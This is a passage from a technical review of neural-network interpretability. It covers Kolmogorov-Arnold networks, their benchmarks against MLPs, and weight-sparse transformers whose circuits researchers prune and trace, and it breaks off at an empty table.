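Size is also the main limit on a KAN's interpretability. The ten-by-ten layer from earlier has 100 curves, and the reader has to understand what each one does and how they combine. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that even if every curve is readable by itself, a KAN may remain interpretable only when it is relatively small.

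### Modules return as a separate tool

*KAN 2.0* offers several tools for finding structure in a network. One of them, auto_swap, applies BIMT's neuron swaps to a network already trained without a length penalty.

The paper tests swapping on two problems. In multitask parity, a network receives ten bits and has to determine for each of five pairs whether the two bits differ. Swapping revealed the five modules in both a KAN and an MLP, and the KAN's modules were simpler. In hierarchical majority voting, nine bits form three groups of three, and the output is the majority of the three groups' majorities. The KAN's modules were visible even before swapping. The MLP's overall structure was still unclear after swapping, although its first layer showed which inputs belonged together.

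These results are relevant to Liu's hope of applying BIMT to existing language models, but the parity problem consists of five unconnected tasks, which is the easiest case for a sorting method.

A user who already knows the modules can impose them with a command that removes all connections between chosen groups of nodes. BIMT, by contrast, was designed to let modules emerge during training.

Another tool looks for modules in the function a network computes, not in its wiring. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. Then the effect of changing x₁ does not depend on x₂, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero. This derivative is zero everywhere for x₁² + sin x₂ but 1 for x₁x₂. Taking the logarithm of f first turns products into sums, so the same test also detects factors. A related test finds groups of inputs that affect the output only through a single combined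 quantity, such as x₁² + x₂². The program repeats these tests on larger and larger groups to draw a tree of the function's parts.

This tree converter found the correct structure in simple examples for both KANs and MLPs, once the networks had trained long enough. For such problems, researchers can therefore recover the modules of an ordinary network without making its wiring readable. However, the tree describes the function rather than the circuit that computes it, so researchers cannot use it to identify which neurons to remove.

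The method is also fragile. According to the paper, results can depend on the seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. Networks learn from a function's values, not its derivatives, and a tiny ripple in the output can greatly change the second derivative. For instance, adding 0.01·sin(100x) changes the output by at most 0.01 but the second derivative by up to 100.

*KAN 2.0* also corrects the original measure of importance. A large curve may contribute nothing to the output if later curves cancel or block its effect, so the new measure works backwards from the output. For (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, the old measure scored x₃ and x₄ higher than x₁ and x₂, while the new one scored all four the same.

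### Rediscovering a relation between knots

Liu and colleagues tested KANs on a real problem from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and its invariants are quantities that stay the same however one deforms it. In 2021, a team at DeepMind trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. The team measured how much each input affected the prediction and identified three important ones. Mathematicians then found a formula that correlates closely with the signature, and proved a theorem about the relation between the two.

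Liu and colleagues used a [17, 1, 14] KAN, in which all the information passes through one hidden node and each output stands for a possible signature. The network has 31 curves and about 200 parameters, and its accuracy was 81.6 per cent. DeepMind's MLP, with about 300,000 parameters, reached 78.0 per cent.

The huge difference in size is weak evidence about KANs, because the MLP was far larger than the problem required. After the preprint appeared, a laboratory at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reached 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues report this unpublished result next to their own.

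The drawing of the KAN showed at once which inputs were important. They were the same three that DeepMind had found: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity μ, and a quantity λ. DeepMind had ranked the imaginary part highest, but the KAN relied most on the real part. Further tests supported the KAN's ranking, since the real part alone gave 65.0 per cent accuracy and the imaginary part alone gave 43.8 per cent.

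Getting a simple formula took more help. In the table, μ_r and μ_i are the real and imaginary parts of μ:

| How the formula arose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians: λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% |
| Automatic, [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% |
| Automatic, [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% |
| Automatic, [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Separate KANs for numerator and denominator | 77.8% |

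The most accurate automatic formula is a complicated mix of exponentials, sines and tangents with more than 20 fitted constants. Tegmark described interpretability to Quanta Magazine as giving someone "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". The KAN produced a formula like that, resembling the mathematicians' own, only after the researchers assumed a ratio of polynomials, and they already knew from DeepMind's work that the answer was a ratio.

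Liu told the magazine that showing how the signature relates to the other invariants is something "MLPs can't do at all". If Liu meant the whole process, DeepMind's work contradicts the claim, because its team used an MLP to help find the relation. The KAN's advantage was replacing some of the analysis with a drawing and automatic curve fitting.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 200 KANs to distinguish real knots from artificial data in which they had shuffled each invariant among the knots, without specifying which invariant to predict. Of the three groups the networks fell into, one learned the relation with the signature again, another learned an equation that holds by definition, and the third learned a known inequality. The researchers considered the findings probably reliable but conceded that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

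### Finding known laws in physics

The paper's other scientific test is on Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps electrons. In some models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped states from those that spread through the material. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to tell the two kinds of state apart, then looked for a formula for the boundary. Theorists had already derived the formulas, so the results were easy to check.

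The paper describes the work as a collaboration between a KAN and an imaginary student named Alice, who makes choices along the way. In the simplest model, she assumes most of the boundary's form, so the KAN has to learn only one curve.

In the next model, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. The KAN ignored an irrelevant fourth input and reached 98.7 per cent accuracy. Because most of its curves looked straight or parabolic, Alice allowed only those two types. The resulting formula was 99.0 per cent accurate. Dividing it by its largest shared factor, the coefficient of αE, gives roughly

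$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 + 0.07E^2 + 0.17\alpha^2 + 0.03E + 0.04\alpha = 0$$

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could drop the small terms and round the rest. But the constant would then round to 3, when the right value is 2. The small terms partly compensate for this error. At E = 2, those containing only E add about 0.35. To correct the constant, she would have to retrain the shorter formula or already know the answer.

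The hardest model has the boundary E + exp(p) − λ cosh(p) = 0, where p sets how quickly the coupling between sites weakens with distance. A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, so Alice used a larger one, which reached 98.4 per cent. Naming the curves automatically gave a long formula with 97.1 per cent accuracy. She then pruned the network, made most curves straight or parabolic, and guessed that p enters through cosh, which gave about 97 per cent accuracy. Using parabolas for p instead of cosh gave 95.4 per cent. Neither formula is the true one, though both separate the states well. High classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a formula is correct, since different boundaries can classify nearly all the examples in the same way.

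*KAN 2.0* applies the newer tools to the stretching of elastic materials and shows that human guidance can hurt as well as help. For one component of the stress, the researchers started from the known law for small deformations and added the determinant of the deformation, which they assumed was important. They recovered the exact law. For another component, the same kind of starting point produced a formula hardly better than the small-deformation law, with an error of 7 × 10⁻³. A KAN that started from random curves found nearly the exact formula, with an error of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The paper suggests that the approximate law was close to a poor solution that training could not escape.

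## How Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have fared in tests

KANs have done well in independent tests on functions built from one-variable pieces. MLPs of the same size have usually been more accurate on images, sound and most other data. Researchers have tested prediction error and computation much more thoroughly than whether people can understand a trained KAN.

### The claim of faster scaling

In 2024, Liu and colleagues claimed that a KAN's error falls faster than an MLP's as the network grows. For cubic splines, their theory predicts an error proportional to 1/P⁴, where P is the number of parameters, so doubling P would divide the error by 16 regardless of how many inputs the function has.

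The number of inputs matters because of the curse of dimensionality. Covering a range with ten points per input takes 100 points for two inputs but 10²⁰ for 20. Liu and colleagues argued that KANs avoid this exponential growth if the function has a smooth KAN representation. They tested the idea on five functions that they knew had such a representation. The KANs came close to the predicted rate of improvement, while the MLPs improved slowly and then levelled off.

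In the doctoral thesis *Singularity Formation*, Wang (2026), a co-author of the KAN paper, repeats this claim and adds an argument about spectral bias, the tendency of MLPs to learn slow variations in a function before rapid ones. On one-dimensional waves, Wang found a strong spectral bias in MLPs and none in KANs, even though the MLPs trained for ten times as many steps.

### Comparisons at equal size and equal computation

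A connection in a KAN has many more parameters than one in an MLP and takes more arithmetic to compute, so comparing networks of the same shape would be unfair. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) therefore compared networks with the same number of parameters, and separately networks with the same number of arithmetic operations. Their networks had one or two hidden layers for most tasks, and up to four for fitting formulas taken from the KAN paper.

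| Field | Tasks | Equal parameters | Equal operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 8 | KAN better on 7 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, similar on the rest |
| Standard machine-learning datasets | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, similar on 1 | Same |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all | MLP better on all |
| Sound | 2 | MLP better on both | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, KAN slightly ahead on 1 | MLP better on 1, slightly ahead on 1 |

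Yu and colleagues picked the best test result at each network size, which inflates the scores of both KANs and MLPs. They tried more settings for KANs, so picking the best results cannot explain the MLPs' lead. In some fields, only the MLPs had normalization layers, but neither had them in the image tests, where MLPs won every time. A different optimizer gave much the same ranking on the four datasets where they tried it.

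In the main image tests, the KANs' hidden layers had at most 16 nodes, which left little room for the information in an image. Yu and colleagues tried up to 32 nodes with the other optimizer, and MLPs still did better on both image datasets. Even wider layers might have helped, but would also have used more parameters.

Liu has written that he designed KANs with small mathematical and physical examples in mind. The results on formulas support that use. The results on images fall outside that purpose, but they count against treating KANs as a general replacement for MLPs.

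Yu and colleagues also looked for the source of the KANs' advantage. A KAN layer is equivalent to an MLP layer that applies its nonlinear functions before the weights, except that the functions are adjustable splines. The researchers therefore gave MLPs spline activations. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas and caught up with KANs on two machine-learning datasets where ordinary MLPs had trailed. The splines hardly helped on images.

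In experiments on four of the datasets, networks with a spline on each connection performed about as well as networks with a spline on each node. The accuracy seems to come from the splines themselves, so the main remaining reason to put them on connections is that they may be easier to read there.

One more test concerned forgetting. In Liu and colleagues' one-input example, a KAN had learned five peaks in turn without losing the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues instead taught networks the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. These are the accuracies after the last stage, for networks with about 400,000 parameters:

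| Network | Digits 0–2 | Digits 3–5 | Digits 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 0% | 0% | 95.1% |
| MLP | 74.5% | 64.6% | 87.7% |

KANs of every size in the test forgot the first six digits completely. A likely reason is that pixels have the same range of brightness whatever the digit, so learning a new digit changes the spline bumps that the old ones depended on, whereas the five peaks lay in different parts of the input range and each used its own bumps.

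### Other comparisons

Some studies favour KANs. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports lower errors for KANs on every task, including a squared error of 15 against the MLP's 2,600 for cubing a number. The cube result is weak evidence because a single KAN connection is built to learn a curve in one variable. An MLP can also fit a cube closely over a limited range, so the large error suggests that its training went badly. On the one classification task, the KAN scored 98.4 per cent and the MLP 96.3 per cent, but the KAN used more than five times as many operations.

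On the more practical problem of forecasting satellite traffic, a 2024 study found KANs more accurate than MLPs with significantly fewer parameters, according to *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*.

KANs have had mixed results on differential equations, which are closer to their intended use. Wang reports that KANs learned faster and had lower errors than MLPs on one such equation. But according to *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 comparison by Shukla and colleagues found spline KANs less accurate and less efficient than MLPs on the problems tested. KANs with polynomials instead of splines were sensitive to the random seed and the polynomial degree.

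Critics have also questioned how much the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem explains. Hou, Ji and colleagues call the link between the theorem and practical KANs tenuous in their critical assessment, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024, last revised September 2025). The review *A Practitioner’s Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the theorem as an inspiration for the design and treats KANs and MLPs as formally equivalent. Liu and colleagues had already moved away from the theorem by adding layers, so this criticism affects the justification for KANs more than their measured results.

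### Why the advantage depends on the function

Ni and colleagues asked whether the faster scaling belongs to KANs or to the functions that Liu and colleagues chose. They considered all functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose values and derivatives up to order n stay between −1 and 1. For a spline KAN that can approximate every such function with an error of at most ε, they proved that

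$$P \ge c\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(4n)}$$

Here P is the number of spline coefficients. The bound holds for errors up to a threshold ε₀, and neither ε₀ nor the constant c depends on the number of inputs. If n = 2 and ε is a sixteenth of ε₀, the right-hand side is c × 2^(d/2), which is about 1,000c for 20 inputs and 10¹⁵c for 100. For functions in general, the number of parameters therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

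The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the range of inputs into a grid of small cells, and consider functions that have either a smooth bump or no bump in each cell. With 20 inputs and only two cells per side, there are already about a million cells.
2. A network that can approximate all these functions must be able to switch every bump on or off independently. For MLPs with suitable activations, known results limit the number of such switches to roughly the square of the number of parameters.
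3. Rewrite the KAN as an MLP of this kind, so that the limit applies to it too. The rewriting may square the number of parameters, which weakens the final bound.

MLPs face the same kind of limit, so this result does not make KANs worse. It is also consistent with the original theorem, which assumed that the target function has a smooth representation in the form of a KAN. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged that there was no general escape from the curse of dimensionality, and Ni and colleagues worked out how many parameters the general case would require. Their proof covers networks made only of splines, without the base function that practical KANs add to each curve or the multiplication nodes of *KAN 2.0*.

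MLPs can also avoid the curse of dimensionality if the function has a suitable structure. Ni and colleagues cite a 2017 result for functions built as a tree, where each step combines two values. An MLP wired in the same way needs a number of units proportional to (d − 1)ε^(−2/n), compared with ε^(−d/n) for general functions. For 100 inputs, n = 2 and an error of 0.01, these are about 9,900 and 10¹⁰⁰, leaving out constants. The MLP's wiring must match the tree to get this saving, just as a KAN must have a suitable shape.

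### Turning a KAN into an MLP

Ni and colleagues then returned to four of the five functions in the original scaling test, leaving out multiplication because cubic splines can represent it exactly. They built a KAN for each function from its known formula, without training, and converted it into an MLP whose activation is the cubic ReLU, (max{0, x})³.

The conversion works because adding shifted copies of this activation can produce any cubic spline. It is easiest to see with straight pieces. A tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2 is

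$$\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + \text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

At x = 1 this gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and at x = 3 it gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. A cubic bump needs five shifted copies of the cubic ReLU, instead of the three copies of the ordinary ReLU that a linear bump needs.

The converted MLP computes the same function as the KAN, so MLPs can represent these functions just as accurately, although the MLPs in the original test did not learn to. When Ni and colleagues counted every weight, the converted MLPs had more parameters than the KANs. But many of those weights are zero, and Ni and colleagues cite another construction that keeps the number of nonzero parameters the same. For these functions, a KAN is a compact way of writing a sparse MLP with an unusual activation.

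The comparison does not show that training would find such an MLP, because Ni and colleagues supplied the formulas. In real problems, the main difficulty is that nobody knows the formula.

### What remains of the original claim

To see when training does favour KANs, Ni and colleagues used functions in which they could adjust how much the inputs mix. Each function is a sum of terms, and each term applies a curve to a weighted sum of s inputs. If s = 1, every curve depends on a single input, as in x₁² + x₂². If s = 2, a term can be (x₁ + x₂)², where the inputs interact.

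With s = 1, KANs had a strong advantage on all four kinds of curve tested. The advantage shrank sharply when the terms mixed inputs. MLPs generally did better at the smallest sizes, but in the main test, with squares of 16 inputs, KANs were ahead again at the largest size, 100,000 parameters.

A KAN's layout suggests an explanation. Its first layer applies curves to single inputs, which is what x₁² + x₂² requires. For (x₁ + x₂)², it must first form the sum using two straight lines, each of which is a spline with many coefficients, whereas an MLP forms the sum with two weights.

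An experiment with sine curves shows that training can fail to find a solution that a network is able to represent. An MLP with sine activations can represent these functions exactly, and with the correct weights its error was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. When it was trained from random weights, its error was 0.54 for 64 inputs with s = 1, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores about 1. Specifying which input each term used reduced the error to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The MLP had trouble finding the single inputs that matter, whereas a KAN treats inputs separately from the start.

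The original claim therefore survives in a narrower form. If a function consists of smooth one-variable curves and a few sums, a KAN can be smaller and easier to train to high accuracy than an ordinary MLP. Many formulas in physics have this structure, but images generally do not. On handwritten digits, Ni and colleagues found the following accuracies:

| Largest number of parameters allowed | MLP | Spline KAN |
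|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5% | 54.8% |
| 20,000 | 94.9% | 89.6% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 500,000 | 98.6% | 97.3% |

At the largest size, the KAN trailed by 1.3 percentage points. BIMT reduced accuracy on the same digits by only 0.3 points, though the experiments differed in many ways.

Ni and colleagues also replaced the digits' labels with random ones, so that the networks could only memorize them. The largest MLP learned all 60,000 labels, while the best KAN reached 19.4 per cent. The KANs also did worse on the real labels, so they did not benefit from being poor at memorizing, although a network that cannot memorize random labels might be less prone to overfitting.

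### What KANs cost to run and train

In the original paper, Liu and colleagues called slow training the main bottleneck of KANs and estimated that KANs usually train ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters. They considered this an engineering problem because they had not tried hard to make their code efficient.

The operation counts make a slowdown of this size plausible. For a cubic spline with five intervals, Yu and colleagues' formula gives about 262 operations per connection, compared with two in an MLP. A KAN connection has about ten parameters, so this is roughly 26 operations per parameter, 13 times as many as in an MLP.

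Much of this work is avoidable after training. For any given input, only four of a cubic spline's bumps are above zero, however many intervals there are. The standard program calculates all of them because graphics processors handle large, regular calculations best. A purpose-built chip could look up only those four. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* calculates that such a chip would need six multiplications per connection, compared with one for an MLP.

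That still leaves a KAN with about six times the multiplications of an MLP of the same shape. A spline KAN with as many multiplications as an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 neurons could have layers only 25 to 29 nodes wide. The estimates come from formulas, not measurements on a chip, and do not show whether the narrower KAN would be as accurate. They also leave out data movement, which could add to a KAN's disadvantage because it stores several numbers for each connection.

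Adding processors speeds up KAN training about as much as it does for other networks. In *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems*, Chen, García-Selfa and Quesada Barriuso (2026) trained KANs to compute x² + y² on up to eight A100 graphics processors. Forty passes through 100,000 examples took 901 seconds on one processor and 151 seconds on eight, a speedup of 5.97, or 74.7 per cent of the ideal.

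Fifteen minutes is a long time for a function that needs only two parabolas. In a separate test, widening the hidden layer from 32 to 256 nodes made training take 7.1 times as long and reduced the final loss only from 0.100 to 0.080. The largest network had 21,542 parameters, far too few to show how a large KAN would behave. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration once and trained no MLP for comparison.

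Better code supports Liu and colleagues' view that part of the problem is engineering. Chen and colleagues cite MatrixKAN, a program that evaluates splines up to about 40 times faster than the standard one. The standard program slows down as the degree of the splines rises and MatrixKAN does not, so the gain is that large only for high-degree splines and should be smaller for cubic ones.

### Are many curves easier to read than many weights?

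Neither Yu and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues tested whether people understood the networks. In the formula tasks, they measured how closely a network's output matched the formula, and a network can match it well without revealing the formula. Liu and colleagues' own examples had already shown this. For knots, automatic naming produced a formula that was accurate but too complicated to explain anything.

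Noise makes it harder to identify the curves correctly. Suppose a trained curve looks like sin x between −0.5 and 0.5. The function 1.414 tanh(0.707x) differs from it by less than 0.001 over that range, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would hide the difference. But at x = 3 the sine is 0.14 and the other function is 1.37, so a reader who chose the wrong function would have a formula that fits the data but fails outside that range.

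Even when a KAN's curves are named correctly, they may not be the only solution. Liu and colleagues found two KANs that multiplied numbers in different ways, both correct. A curve may therefore show how one network works without being something another training run would reproduce. Testing this would require training many KANs on the same noisy data and checking how often they lead to the same correct formula.

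Depth causes a further problem, because simple curves can combine into complicated ones. For example, a KAN could have one node in each layer and the parabola 4x(1 − x) on every connection. This curve has one peak between 0 and 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, three times gives four, and ten times gives 512, so a reader would recognize every curve in the drawing but be unable to sketch the output.

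Each layer of this network also roughly doubles small reading errors on average, so an error of 0.001 can become as large as the output after ten layers. This is an extreme case, and trained networks are often smoother, but it shows that being able to read each part of a network is not enough to predict what the whole network does.

A wider KAN is harder to read. A KAN with four inputs, two hidden layers of five nodes and one output has 50 curves, and 100 routes from an input to the output. Each route passes through three curves, and every node along the way adds in values from other routes. An MLP of the same shape has 50 weights, each a single number. The KAN is easier to read than the MLP only if most of its curves are pruned or turn out to be familiar functions.

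A study could test how much this helps human readers by giving them either a KAN or an equally accurate MLP and asking them to predict the effect of changing an input or removing a node. Their accuracy would be better evidence than the impression that a drawing looks clear.

### KANs in larger models

According to Yu and colleagues, developers had already combined KANs with convolutional networks, vision transformers and other standard designs by July 2024. Early evidence on scaling up was discouraging. The workshop paper *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs* reports that KANs matched or outperformed MLPs on small problems with fewer parameters, but needed more computation and performed worse on real-world tasks.

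GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, of which 57 million are weights in its MLP layers. Replacing each of these weights with a ten-parameter curve would take about 570 million parameters, more than four times as many as the whole model has now.

Keeping the original number of parameters would mean shrinking each hidden layer from 3,072 nodes to about 307, fewer than the 768 values that enter it. The model would then have about 5.7 million curves, so a reader would still need a way to find the few that matter for a given behaviour.

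## Sparse and modular language models without a spatial layout

BIMT makes a network sparser and shortens the connections that remain. Several newer methods make networks sparse or modular without giving the neurons positions. Researchers have applied some of them to language models, where BIMT has barely been tried, so these methods are a good test of whether geometry is necessary.

### Keeping only the largest weights

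At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights at exactly zero. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

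For example, if a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 and is limited to two nonzero weights, the second part keeps 0.9 and −0.5 and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace another. Training starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

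Gao and colleagues set the number of surviving connections directly, whereas BIMT users can control it only through λ. Unlike BIMT's penalty, their method of removing connections does not shrink the surviving weights, and it treats all connections alike, regardless of which neurons they join.

This also avoids two of the problems that Liu and colleagues had with transformers. Residual connections forced BIMT to use the same order of entries in every layer, but a model without spatial positions needs no order. LayerNorm also made inactive neurons active. Gao and colleagues use a variant, RMSNorm, that rescales a list of values without shifting it, so 4, 0, 0, 0 becomes 2, 0, 0, 0 and the zeros stay zero. Shrinking all the weights and relying on normalization to scale the result back up would not bypass the limit, because it applies to the number of nonzero weights and not their size.

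The models combine the sparse network with a full table of which token tends to follow which, so that the network does not have to use its few weights to store common pairs. Gao and colleagues accept this dense part because its meaning is obvious.

### Counting the edges of a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

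For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could perform it. In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that residual connections carry from layer to layer. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct answer.

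Mean ablation can reveal parts of a circuit that activation patching, the method Nainani used on BIMT networks, does not. In the set-or-string task, both inputs of a pair contain the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies it.

At the same loss on ordinary Python code, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

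However, counting edges favours sparse models. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse network might connect the same nodes with 15. A later replication that counted nodes still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, so the choice of measure does not fully explain the advantage.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

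1. An early MLP layer computes two signals from each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

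The following numbers are invented to show the second step. An attention head turns its scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

| Token | Score from the first signal | Share of attention | Second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| opening double mark | 5 | 98.7% | +1 |
| hello | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

The head's output is 0.987, so the model closes the string with a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the output would be −0.987.

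The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think it might therefore be possible to find such a circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple.

A second circuit determines whether a row of a list should end with one or two closing brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat.

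The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error. These results test the explanation better than the circuit's size does, because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs.

The bracket circuit is also harder to trace. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without data from the task.

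BIMT's connectivity graph shows an entire network, but the reader has to work out what each module does. Gao and colleagues' diagrams show only the part of a network that matters for one task, and the positions of the nodes have no meaning, but the activations and connections are often easy to interpret.

### Wider models and their price

Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions more accurate.

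A matrix with 16,384 nonzero weights illustrates why this can happen. If it connects 1,024 neurons to 1,024 others, each receiving neuron has 16 connections on average. At twice the width, with the same number of nonzero weights, each has eight, so its function should be easier to describe. The number of possible connections quadruples, which increases the number of circuits that training could produce. A wider model also has less need for superposition.

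Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training and using a dense model of similar ability. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost". He considers having to train a special model a downside of the method, but accepts it because doing so keeps the circuits clean.

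Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors have tensor cores, which are units that multiply large blocks of numbers. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, but only about 33 are nonzero if the matrix keeps 1 weight in 1,000. The processor's other units can skip the zeros, but on an H100 they do only about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores.

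Skipping zeros would solve only part of the problem in training, because the program calculates a gradient for every possible weight, including those at zero, to decide which weights to keep. Calculating these gradients requires multiplying two dense matrices. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to make training more efficient, but they argue that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

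They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability, and suggest a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) as a realistic aim.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues do not expect to train a frontier model this way, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges. Before each attention and MLP layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part does the reverse.

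Training rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also runs combinations that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and rewards outputs close to the dense model's. Otherwise, the sparse model could learn to make the same predictions in a completely different way.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found the channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. For a string that opened with a double mark, they set this channel to its value for a single mark. When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the dense model treat `return True` more like `while True`, which ends in a colon.

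These edits show that the dense model represents the same information and uses it in its predictions, but the two models could still use it through different circuits. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. One of their proposals for frontier models is to build a bridged sparse model for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would take less computation than explaining everything the model does.

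### Small circuits that mislead

The replication that counted nodes also raised doubts about the pruning. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on short stories in a children's style and found circuits that performed a task differently from the full model.

The clearest example uses sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so two rules predicted the pronoun correctly, either matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people have the same gender, the rules disagree and only the first is right.

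The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were small and accurate on the original data but gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences, which means they followed a different rule from the full model.

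Drori tested pruning on a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, and it still found a circuit. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to reach a loss below 0.05, compared with about ten for the ordinary pronoun task. In other circuits, nodes responded to different things before and after pruning, so a description based on the pruned circuit was wrong for the full model.

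One reason is that nodes are pruned according to their effect on the loss. Suppose two nodes contribute +3 and −2 to the score for the right answer. Removing only the second raises the score by 2, which improves the circuit's performance but misrepresents the model. A researcher commenting on the post suggested removing random or deliberately awkward sets of nodes instead, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient choice of which nodes to remove.

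Drori mostly set removed activations to zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. Mean ablation may be more faithful, but it led to circuits of about 100 nodes even for choosing between "he" and "she". The examples therefore do not show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion against sparse training. The bracket circuit is the best supported, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model would make.

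### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters, without choosing a particular task. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model was then given those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions as rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered when the current token was `import` or `from`.

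To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. If the rule is good, the first restoration recovers most of the lost performance and the second recovers little. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.0001, it recovers 90 per cent of the lost performance. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase to 0.0008, it recovers 20 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

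These are the shares of nonzero weights with a passing rule. In the last column, the rule had to work reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
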